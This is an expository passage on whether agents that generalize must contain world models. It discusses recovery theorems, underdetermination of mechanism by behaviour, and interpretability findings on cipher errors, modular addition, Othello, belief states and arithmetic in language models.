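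$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

If the more likely outcome has a probability of 80%, then $m$ is 0.3 and the shortfall $\delta$ is $0.75w$, so an agent that falls 5% short on such bets must bet wrongly about 6.7% of the time. When the outcomes are equally likely, wrong bets don't lower the agent's success rate, so that rate provides no information about what the agent has learned. The theorem requires only a low *average* shortfall over the tests in an evaluation, so an agent can meet the requirement while failing some tests badly.

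The same formula leads to a result about memory. Suppose a robot sees someone put a key in one of two identical drawers. There is a 90% chance that the key will still be there later, and otherwise it will be in the other drawer. The closed drawers look the same whichever one the person used. If the robot's memory is also the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way in both, and its average shortfall across them is at least 44%. A robot that does better must have something inside it that differs according to which drawer the person used.

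A single bet shows only which outcome the agent treats as more likely. Nayebi recovers the probability by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and repeating this for $K$ lotteries with evenly spaced odds. The mean squared error of the resulting estimates is at most $2\delta + 1/(4K^2)$, where $\delta$ is the agent's average shortfall. With ten lotteries and an average shortfall of 1%, the typical error is at most about 0.15.

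Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, stays closer to the original either-or goals. The extension covers agents that act partly at random, if they fail less than half the time, since otherwise an agent could pass by tossing a coin. It also covers environments where every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls "somewhat counterintuitive".

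This is because the goals refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. In the proof, the best strategy after the first choice is to move at random, so the agent needs to know the probabilities only for the first choice. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know anything about the hidden world.

In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav make the more modest claim that the agent encodes a model of its *observations*. They assume that the investigator can repeatedly return the agent to the same situation by resetting the environment.

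### How much one goal requires

All these results assume an agent that can pursue many goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask how much information about its environment there is in an agent that pursues one goal perfectly. Their agent sees the current state, has no memory and always takes the same action in the same state. Some states give more reward than others, and the agent collects as much reward as it can.

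With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ policies of this kind. Harwood and colleagues start from complete ignorance, treating all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. They prove that almost every environment has a single best policy, and that each policy is best in an equal share of environments. The second point follows from symmetry, because exchanging the effects of two actions turns an environment that suits one policy into an environment that suits another. Finding out which policy is best therefore divides the range of possible environments by $m^n$, which provides exactly

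$$\log_2 m^n = n \log_2 m$$

bits of information. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Describing the environment fully would take 1,900 independent probabilities, so perfection at one goal requires very little of the available information.

A table of the policy, listing one of five actions for each of 20 states, also takes 46 bits, so all the information the theorem guarantees would fit in that table. Harwood and colleagues say they make "no claims about the form or implementation" of an internal world model.

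### A table with the right entries

The result about the sticky door has the same limitation. A robot could store the probability 0.3 and work out each bet from it, or store a list that reads "more than" for $k$ up to 2 and "at most" from 3 onwards. The investigator's procedure would return 0.3 for both robots, because its only input is the robot's choices.

Storing such lists for a whole environment need not take much space. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. If the investigator asks about 100 attempts at each, the agent needs roughly 200,000 yes-or-no entries, or 25 kilobytes. To get back to the right state after each attempt, it also needs a list of 400 actions, one for every pair of current and target states. A table for *every* goal of that depth would be far too big to build, but that is because of the number of goals, as with Block's machine,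 and not because of the recovery procedure.

Whoever filled in the smaller table had to know the probabilities or be extraordinarily lucky, so the table holds information about the environment. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Their theorem therefore establishes that the policy contains domain information, but leaves open whether any internal state corresponds to the door.

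A theorem that starts from behaviour alone cannot rule out a lookup table, because whatever it proves about one system is true of every system that behaves the same way. Ruling out a table also takes a premise about the system itself. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, for example, rules out the tree of binary strings only for machines with a finite number of states.

Nayebi's memory theorem proves somewhat more than recovery, because it limits what an agent can forget and still perform well. But memory in this theorem can be any function of the agent's history, including a complete transcript, so an agent that recorded everything and looked up each transcript in a table would satisfy it.

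Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar theorem and note that it shows memory must separate certain situations but doesn't show how. They tested it in a small maze with a fork, where the controls for up and down were swapped in some episodes. An agent without memory reached the right end 19% of the time, worse than picking an arm at random. Two agents that kept a running summary in a recurrent network succeeded 75% and 78% of the time, and an agent given a raw record of its last few positions and actions succeeded 88% of the time.

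All three agents with memory had to try one arm to find out whether the controls were swapped. When they came back to the fork, a simple classifier could tell from their internal states whether the controls were swapped, with at least 97% accuracy. So the theorem's prediction was right, but the agent that kept a raw record met it as well as the agents that built summaries.

A second theorem from Yamin and colleagues shows that a decoder can recover transition probabilities from an agent's memory. It assumes that the memory is good enough to predict how well each action would do at certain goals. Those goals are chosen so that the actions' performance reveals the transition probabilities, which means much of the conclusion is already in the assumption.

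Nayebi also derives *informational modularity*, which means that if an evaluation contains separate blocks of tests, the agent's memory must keep the distinctions that each block depends on. Suppose some tests depend on whether a door is locked and others on whether a lamp is on. An agent could record these facts with two switches, or with one dial that has four positions in an arbitrary order. Both designs satisfy the theorem, though only the switches store each fact in a separate part.

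Nayebi also proves that two nearly perfect agents must sort their histories into the same groups, provided that neither one's memory makes unnecessary distinctions. This resembles the uniqueness of the three-state machine for remainders. But here Nayebi assumes that the memories make no unnecessary distinctions, and the theorem doesn't show that training would produce such memories. Training did not find Shaw and colleagues' compact solution for parity, for example. The agents' memories also match only up to relabelling, and the two switches and the dial are the same up to relabelling too.

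### Whether language models meet the assumptions

A language model comes closest to meeting these assumptions in a closed setting such as a board game. The model can see the whole board, the rules don't change, and if the game is simple enough, researchers can compare the model's results with the best possible ones. In conversation, most of what matters is hidden and circumstances keep changing. Researchers can't calculate the best achievable chance of calming an angry customer, for example, so they can't determine a model's failure rate.

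Nayebi suggests that the lottery method could be applied to the most advanced agents in open-ended settings. But the method's guarantee depends on how far the agent falls short of the best possible bets. When an event happens only once, we can see whether a bet succeeded, but usually not whether it was the best one to make.

A language model outputs its next-token probabilities directly, so we don't need a recovery theorem for text prediction. The average training penalty is lowest when these probabilities match the true ones. The result about short-sighted agents doesn't apply here, because it concerns agents that reveal only their choices. The output is therefore a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, but the environment it describes is text.

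The argument must connect that text to the things it is about. The recovery theorems don't do this, because they take the environment's list of states as given. If we treat the text as what the model observes and the rest of the world as hidden, Cifuentes's point about goals applies: a system judged only on its observations may not need information about the hidden states.

A competent system needs information about any hidden state that affects what it will observe later. If a story says that Ana put the key in the left drawer and later has her open a drawer to get it, a model that predicts the later sentence well must predict differently than if she had put the key in the right drawer. Nayebi's memory theorem makes this requirement precise. But a transformer can meet it by looking back at the word "left" when predicting the later sentence, without having kept track of the key in between.

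## Which behaviour can tell one mechanism from another

A model predicts the same drawer whether it keeps track of Ana's key or only looks back at the word "left". This is an example of *underdetermination*, in which the evidence fits more than one explanation. Mathematicians had already encountered the problem when studying sealed machines, and psychologists when studying human minds.

### Sealed machines and mental pictures

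In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied what someone could learn about a sealed machine by pressing its buttons and watching what it does. He proved that no finite experiment can single out one machine from all possible machines. If the experiment is a thousand presses long, a different machine could count the presses, respond to all of them just as the first one would, and then respond differently to the next.

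The second machine needs extra internal states to keep count, so it helps the experimenter to know the largest number of states the machine could have. Moore showed that if the experimenter knows this number and the machine can get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment is enough to predict how the machine will behave from then on. But a machine that works like a combination lock does nothing unusual until someone enters the right sequence, so the experimenter may have to try nearly every sequence. A language model's finite weights limit its possible states, but the limit is far too high for anyone to finish such an experiment.

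Even complete knowledge of a machine's behaviour may not reveal how it works. Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same steps to produce them. One person might work out 25 × 16 in columns, while another halves one number and doubles the other to get 50 × 8, then 100 × 4. Both answer 400. The second person's method is more awkward for 25 × 17, because 17 is odd. Pylyshyn thought that differences in how long problems take and how hard they are could therefore be evidence about the steps.

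Psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as abstract descriptions. In one experiment, people took longer to decide whether a letter was normal or a mirror image the further it was tilted, which suggests that they were turning a picture in their heads. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, replied that a rival theory can match these times too. People might instead have had a list of the letter's lines and the angle of its axis, and changed that angle by a small amount at each step, which would also take longer for larger tilts.

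Anderson's general argument starts with any theory in which a process $T$ turns one internal state into the next. Let $f$ translate each state into a different kind of representation, without giving two states the same translation. The rival theory then uses the process

$$T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1},$$

which translates the state back, carries out the original step and translates the result. With matching processes for taking in stimuli and producing responses, the rival predicts the same behaviour. It also predicts the same reaction times, provided that its operations are fast enough.

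Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions, partly because the states of two rival theories need not be related by a reversible translation. For example, an adding machine that ignores the units digits is easy to distinguish from the school method by its behaviour. It discards information that the school method uses, so no translation can recover the school method's states from the machine's.

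When the translation exists, the rival passes through a matching state at every step. Anderson accepted that the difference between two such theories then becomes almost meaningless. The difference still matters for structured representation, because $f$ matches whole states and need not match their parts. For example, $f$ can translate the two switches for the door and the lamp into the single four-position dial. Anderson thought only physiological evidence could finally settle whether mental images are pictorial. Researchers have equivalent evidence for language models, since they can examine and change the internal states.

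### Comparing mechanisms by probability

Behaviour supports mechanism $A$ over mechanism $B$ to the extent that $A$ made the behaviour more likely:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{behaviour})}{P(B \mid \text{behaviour})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid A)}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid B)}.$$

The first ratio on the right is the relative plausibility of the two mechanisms before we observe the behaviour. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the behaviour favours one mechanism over the other. If one mechanism is among Anderson's perfect mimics of the other, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and we have to choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity.

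Suppose that a model does 100 sums with three-digit numbers and gets 90 right. In 20 of the sums, a carry has to pass through a column whose digits add up to nine, as in 348 + 256. One hypothesis is that the model carries correctly but makes random slips in 10% of sums of every kind. The other is that it uses rules of thumb that fail on 40% of the sums with long carries and 2.5% of the rest. The expected numbers of errors are:

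| Mechanism | 80 ordinary sums | 20 sums with long carries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct method with random slips | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Rules of thumb | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The score of 90 barely distinguishes the correct method with random slips from rules of thumb. The chance of exactly ten errors is about 13% with random slips and 15% with rules of thumb, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. But if eight of the ten errors are on long carries, that pattern is about 16,000 times as likely with rules of thumb as with random slips. Someone who initially thought the correct method was 100 times as probable as the rules of thumb should now think the rules of thumb are about 160 times as probable as the correct method.

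This comparison covers only two mechanisms. A model that has the correct method but often loses a carry while passing it through a column would also make most of its errors on long carries. Distinguishing that mechanism from the rules of thumb would take other evidence, such as whether the model fails on the same sums each time.

Queloz and Beckmann treat patterned errors as a sign of understanding, because a good mental model goes wrong where its assumptions don't hold, whereas an agent without understanding fails erratically. In the example, however, the rules of thumb produce patterned errors and the correct method produces scattered ones. A pattern is evidence for whichever mechanism we would expect to produce it, which may be a shallow one.

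The same test result can also mean different things for a person and a model, because a mechanism that is plausible beforehand in one may be less plausible in the other. Millière and Buckner discuss tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe. In 2023 Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories in which someone has a false belief. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories, such as making a mislabelled bag transparent so that the character could see inside, and performance fell sharply. That fall is much more likely if a model relies on memorized stories than if it has a general ability to reason about beliefs.

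Millière and Buckner add that even success on the altered stories would be weaker evidence of a theory of mind in a model than in a child. Psychologists have independent reasons to think that people have a theory of mind, including how early it appears. Unlike most children, a model may also have been exposed to thousands of published false-belief tests.

### What GPT-4's mistakes with ciphers revealed

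Simple ciphers are a real case in which the mechanisms predict different errors. A *shift cipher* moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW. Decoding takes the same steps whether the message is ordinary English or nonsense. Yet McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Embers of Autoregression* that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When reversing a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

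McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from the way models are trained. A system that has learned to predict likely text should lean towards likely answers even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They also expected models to do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12, partly because people use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

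Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, set out what different mechanisms should do across all 25 shifts:

| Mechanism | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact rule | 100% at every shift |
| Rule with a chance of error at each step | Lower when letters have further to move |
| Memory of common cases | Highest at a shift of 13 |
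| Preference for probable answers | Higher for real words than for nonsense |

GPT-4 decoded seven-letter strings from a shift cipher one letter at a time. The strings ranged from words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". The results combined three patterns. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. It fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and rose again from 20 to 25, where moving a few letters forward gives the same result as moving many back. It also spiked at 13, even though that shift requires the most steps when a decoder can go in either direction.

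GPT-4's written steps show the preference for real words directly. With a shift of 4, it wrote at least one wrong letter in these steps but still gave the right final answer for 34 of 100 common words, compared with only 1 of 100 nonsense strings.

An exact rule would not produce these results, and memory of common cases doesn't explain why accuracy falls steadily as the number of steps increases. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was reasoning noisily, influenced by memory and by the probability of the answer. Its preference for probable answers is strong evidence against an exact rule but much weaker evidence against an unreliable one. Someone reading smudged handwriting also favours real words, which is reasonable if most messages are in ordinary English.

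GPT-4 was nearly perfect when the same problem used numbers instead of letters. If it had one procedure for moving things along a sequence, its scores on the two versions should have been similar, unless the errors came from converting letters to positions. Prabhakar and colleagues tested this possibility by including each letter's position in the prompt. Accuracy improved, but errors and the spike at 13 remained.

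These results are weak evidence of how well current models decode ciphers, but researchers have found related effects in some later models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way of generating prompts that spell out a strategy, and reports the largest gains on uncommon shifts. The prompts may have helped by explaining what to do when a letter passes the end of the alphabet. If so, some of the earlier failures came from one step that models handled badly but could handle better when told how.

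Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters favour no shift, but each model preferred some shifts to others, and these preferences differed between models. Cheng and colleagues used the probabilities of the answers to infer a starting preference that would explain them. They describe this preference as a summary of the model's behaviour that need not correspond to anything stored inside the model.

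### Effort

A model that makes no errors leaves no error patterns to study, but some problems may still be harder for it than others. Reasoning models make this visible because they write more steps when a problem requires them.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the earlier tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. It was far more accurate than GPT-4, especially on rare tasks, though its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% when using the second letter, but it wrote far more tokens for the second task, which suggests that this task was harder despite the nearly equal scores.

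An exact procedure for picking out letters might take slightly longer to reach the second letter than the first, but a large difference is more likely if the model has a well-practised method for ordinary acronyms and has to work out those made from second letters. The evidence is mixed, though, because three of the five tasks showed almost no difference in tokens between their common and rare versions. One of those was sorting, but on a harder test, where every word in the list began with the same letter, o1 was still more accurate at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

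The way the number of steps grows with the size of a problem can also distinguish mechanisms. Finding a stored answer needn't take more steps for a large sum than for a small one, while adding column by column takes additional steps for each extra digit. The number of tokens a model writes is an imperfect measure of those steps, because the model may do some of the work without writing it down, or write more only because it is checking its answer.

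### Abilities that change together

Two mechanisms that behave identically now may behave differently once something changes them. The philosopher Gareth Evans used this in 1981 to answer W. V. Quine's doubt that there is any fact about which of two theories a speaker follows when both give every sentence the same meaning. His example is a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences such as "Alan is bald". One theory of what its speakers know has a separate entry for each sentence. Another has an entry for each of the twenty words and a rule for combining them. Both theories give all hundred sentences the same meanings.

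Evans replied that the theories differ in what they imply about the causes of the speaker's abilities. If a speaker has one entry for "Alan", a single internal state helps to explain how they understand all ten sentences about Alan. Someone who knows the predicates could then learn a new name from one sentence and understand it in nine others. An injury that destroyed the entry for "Alan" would remove the speaker's understanding of all ten sentences at once. If each sentence had its own entry, we would expect neither result. Martin Davies developed the proposal further in the 1980s, including how speakers revise their understanding. A speaker who finds out that they misunderstood "bald" should change how they understand every sentence that contains it.

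Observing the effects of damage addresses what Anderson's theorem leaves open. If a door and a lamp have either separate switches or one shared dial, breaking one switch affects only the door or only the lamp, while damaging the dial is likely to affect both.

Researchers can apply the same test to a language model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. Suppose the examples are sums in which 7 + 8 makes 16, such as 37 + 48 = 86 and 17 + 28 = 46. A model that stores each sum separately should change only those answers. A model that has learned a rule about numbers ending in 7 and 8 should also give 76 for 57 + 18. A model that uses one stored fact about 7 + 8 in every column should make that change too, and should also give 163 for 71 + 82. Sums without a 7 and an 8 in the same column should stay the same, so researchers can use them to check that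 the training hasn't damaged the model's arithmetic in general.

In a 2024 experiment that fits this design well, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. None of the training examples said which city it was. Afterwards, the models could often say that it was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it. Storing the distances one by one wouldn't explain those other answers. This is good evidence that the models had connected what they learned about distances to their other information about Paris. The ability was less reliable in smaller models and on more complicated problems.

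A change that fails to spread is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may store the new examples as exceptions and leave the existing mechanism unchanged. Such a failure can still show that two abilities are separate when a model learns one and not the other. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts that gave a person's name followed by a description, such as the film the person had directed. The models could then give the description when prompted with the name, but when prompted with the description, they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. Models can usually do both when the fact is in the prompt.

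## What has been found inside models that generalize

Error patterns and fine-tuning give only indirect evidence about a model's mechanism. If the argument from behaviour is right, models that generalize should contain structured representations, and researchers can test this by examining the models' internal states. The evidence so far supports this prediction well for some small networks and poorly for others, with full language models somewhere in between.

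### Reading internal states and changing them

Researchers often start with a *probe*, a small program that learns to work out some fact about the domain from a model's internal states, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. If the probe succeeds, the states contain the information, but the model may not use it. So researchers also *intervene* by changing the internal states until the probe gives a different reading, then checking whether the model's output changes to match.

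Probes can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing, because an untrained network scrambles its input without destroying it, and a probe may learn to unscramble it. In one experiment from *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), probes reached an $R^2$ of at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 after. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) A high score is therefore little evidence of what a network has learned unless researchers compare it with the score for an untrained network or a similar control.

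### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the most complete account of a trained network's method in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network memorized those pairs and later grokked, getting nearly all the others right. Storing every answer takes about 87,000 bits. The network had about 226,000 weights, enough at 3.6 bits each to store the answers nine times over, so its capacity alone couldn't rule out a lookup table.

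Its weights showed that it places the numbers around a circle, like a clock face with 113 hours. It adds two numbers by combining their angles, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. For inputs $a$ and $b$, each possible answer $c$ then gets the score

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

which is highest when $c$ is correct. Here $k$ is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds around the circle. If $k$ is 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. The network uses five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2.

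Interventions confirmed this account. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing the others slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one part of the network with the formulas they had inferred, without changing its accuracy. This network has structured representation in the full sense, because its states correspond to numbers and its operations to adding them, and its answers depend on both.

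Other networks may reach the same answers differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the Clock and describes an alternative, the Pizza, which averages the two positions on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, for example, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 8 and 8 all add up to 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of the third is at 8, directly opposite. All three midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on.

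The Pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre of the dial, which lies on every line. The networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it scored 91.4%, while a Clock network scored 100%. With all their circles, both networks were perfectly accurate, so a test score could not have distinguished them.

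Many of the networks did neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They examined one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks and found that its neurons formed the same filled-in disc as a Pizza network's. Across hundreds of networks they trained themselves, the two designs were almost indistinguishable by this measure. They conclude that the Clock could exist but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural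 Networks* (2025) likewise proposes that networks that appear to use different methods share a single abstract one.

If they are right, networks are more alike in structure than they first seemed, but the description of that structure that researchers gave in 2023 was partly wrong. Experts with complete access to a tiny network still disagree about how it adds, so a network's answers alone are unlikely to settle such questions.

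Researchers can also easily miss structure in a network. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing them with the wrong mathematical tool. Multiplication turns into addition if each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3<sup>2</sup> and 6 is 3<sup>3</sup>, so 2 × 6 is 3<sup>5</sup>, which is 5. After relabelling the numbers by their exponents, the paper found that the network turned out to be adding with a few frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features of this kind even in a network that does modular addition with images.

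### A board the model never saw

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over any opposing discs trapped between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares in the order they were played, with no information about the board or the rules. The move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model wasn't just reproducing memorized games.

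A probe could read the contents of each Othello square from the trained network with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained one. Li and colleagues then changed the internal states so that the probe's output for a square switched to a disc of the other colour, and compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The two sets of moves differed by an average of 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce.

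These results needed a fairly complicated probe, which might have computed part of the board state itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network organizes the board by whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than by black and white. With those categories, a probe that only took weighted sums of the internal numbers identified the board state with up to 99.6% accuracy. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the internal states made the network predict moves as if a disc had changed owner.

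Working out the board is only part of how the network chooses moves. If it always worked out the board first, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. But from about the middle of the game, the moves often appeared first. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest that the network has a shortcut for crowded boards, where more of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Changing the board inside the network still changed its moves late in the game, so the network seems to use both methods.

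*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained models of several sizes and designs, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and measured how well their internal representations could be matched to one another. It presents the results as evidence, more direct than that of earlier work, that such models learn the board.

The training data matter too. Li and colleagues trained another copy of their network on championship games between people. It made illegal moves 5% of the time, and the probe's error rate never fell below 9.4%. The championship dataset was over a hundred times smaller, so the difference may come from the amount of data, the narrower range of positions in expert play, or both.

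### Keeping track of a hidden state

The moves in an Othello game fully determine the board, but most text leaves its reader unsure about something. Researchers study this uncertainty with *hidden Markov processes*, which move at random among hidden states and print a symbol at each step. One simple process prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, over and over. Someone who starts reading partway through and sees a 1 can't tell whether it is the fixed 1 or a random one, though the fixed 1 is twice as likely. If another 1 follows, that second 1 must be the random digit, so the next symbol will be 0.

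The reader's probabilities for the hidden states make up a *belief state*. If the list $\eta$ holds the current probabilities, and the table $T^{(x)}$ holds the chances of printing $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, then seeing $x$ changes the belief state to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$ adds up the entries, so that the new probabilities total 1.

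In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on the printed symbols alone. They used the theory to predict how belief states should be arranged inside the networks, and simple probes found that arrangement even when it was a fractal. One process had 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The network kept those states apart, even though it was trained to predict the next symbol. The distances between its internal states matched the distances between belief states ($R^2$ = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2$ = 0.31).

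*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks form the same arrangements. But these networks were trained only on a single process, unlike language models.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six ordinary language models with up to 9 billion weights. The researchers prompted each model with 20,000 symbols from each of 40 processes it had almost certainly never seen. The best probes for belief states had an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, while control probes trained on shuffled belief states scored very low. When the researchers inserted a different belief state into the later layers, the predictions shifted to match it, but inserting a random one did not have this effect.

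In the model that Balcells and colleagues report on most fully, the outputs were typically only as accurate as predictions based on the last three to five symbols, so someone who saw only the outputs could reasonably have guessed that the model was using a short-range table. Balcells and colleagues are careful about the causal result, because a belief state includes the prediction for the next symbol, and that part alone could explain the change in output. They also chose processes that the models predicted well.

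Two other studies from 2026 used text closer to ordinary language and found weaker evidence. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), a language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a program nudged it in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, switching from time to time to a neighbouring direction. A small transformer trained on these documents partly tracked the direction ($R^2$ = 0.49). But a control model, trained on text in which the directions changed in no particular order, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Much of the first model's score could therefore come from recognizing the style of the last few words. The evidence that it had learned the ring was stronger, since its internal states fitted the true order better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

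In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion weights, for belief states about ordinary text. Five of the 13 candidates passed a test of whether the whole arrangement predicted the next word better than any single part of it. Only one of those five also did well in an intervention test, and it seemed to track whether a passage was in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

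### Small sums in large models

Single concepts are easier to find in full language models than methods are. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2024 study in which Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages. When Anthropic raised the pattern to ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote that it *was* the bridge. The pattern corresponds to one part of the world and affects the output, but structured representation also requires relations between parts.

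Addition is a better test of relations, and three studies of it seem to disagree. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined several language models, including Llama 3, and described their arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the probability of the answers that fit. No single neuron determines the sum, but their combined effect favors the correct answer.

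In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that some of the same models use trigonometry to add. The models represent each number as a point on a helix, which winds around several circles while rising in a straight line. One circle repeats every 10 numbers, so it gives the last digit, and the position along the line gives the approximate size. The models add by combining two of these points, much as in the Clock algorithm.

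Also in 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum, while a parallel path computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The estimate has to narrow the sum to ten consecutive numbers, because only one of those ends in 5. The averaging machine that used only tens digits could only narrow the sum of a number in the forties and one in the thirties to between 70 and 88, which includes both 75 and 85.

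Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same thing at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic on its own, but together with similar neurons it also reads a position on a circle that repeats every 10. Anthropic's two paths correspond fairly well to the line and the circle. Researchers still disagree about how orderly the whole collection is. Calling the neurons an algorithm is reasonable if together they cover every pair of numbers evenly, but Nikankin's description is better if they leave gaps where few patterns overlap.

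On any of these accounts, the models hold usable information about the size and last digit of a number, and they use the same parts for many sums. None of the studies found the school method, although Claude described carrying the 1 when asked how it had added 36 and 59. The studies also concentrated on small numbers, and a model may use a different method for ten-digit numbers than for two-digit ones.

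### Right answers from incoherent models

Other networks have performed very well on ordinary tests without a coherent model of their domain. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always gave legal turns, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their internal states. The researchers then used a test based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem to check whether the models allowed the same continuations after two routes that ended at the same intersection. The models often didn't. The map that best fitted their directions contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets.

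Because of this error, the share of valid journeys fell from nearly all to about two-thirds when the researchers replaced about one in a hundred of a model's chosen turns with a different legal turn. Models trained on random routes did better than those trained on the shortest routes, which rarely include a recovery from a wrong turn.

Vafa and colleagues derived the incoherent map from the models' outputs, so it is a finding about behaviour. A defender of the argument can therefore fairly say that these models failed step 1, because they weren't competent over the full range of routes. But someone who had tested only ordinary journeys would have accepted step 1 and inferred a street map that wasn't there.

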